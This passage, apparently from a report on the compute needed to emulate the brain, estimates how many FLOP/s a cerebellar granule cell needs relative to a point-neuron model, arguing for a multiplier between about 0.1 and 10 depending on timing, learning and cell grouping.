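The case for a multiplier of one is strongest when a simulation only has to reproduce how the layer recodes its inputs from moment to moment. The cell is compact and has four inputs, and models made of threshold units separate patterns well. A simulation on the K computer that used simple neurons also produced plausible activity in a reflex. There is little evidence that a simulation needs more than a point neuron to reproduce average firing rates over tens of milliseconds in an animal that has already learned its task.

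A multiplier of a few is more realistic if the simulation has to reproduce timing. Mossy fibre synapses weaken with use and recover at different speeds, and in Barri and colleagues' model this was enough to time a learned blink. Their simplified synapses bring the multiplier to between 4 and 7, depending on how one counts the point neuron. Adding every mechanism that has a compute estimate in the earlier sections brings it to between 14 and 22. That higher range assumes that all the mechanisms matter for behaviour and that a program updates each one every millisecond in every cell. Neither assumption is likely, so a multiplier between 1 and 10 covers most of what the evidence supports for a granule cell that takes part in timing and learning.

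A multiplier below one is possible if cells share their computation. All the synapses of one mossy fibre might use the same variables for tiring and recovery, as in Barri and colleagues' model, which would remove most of the extra computation for timing. To use less computation than a point neuron model, a program would also have to replace groups of cells with single units. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that models of this kind could simulate the whole brain with less than 10¹³ FLOP/s, because neurons are noisy and often act together.

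If one unit could replace ten granule cells, the multiplier would be 0.1, and the total in the second row of the table would fall by about half, from 1.3 × 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The recordings and silencing experiments described earlier suggest that this grouping could work for a few practised movements, but probably not for a simulation that has to learn new tasks as an animal does.
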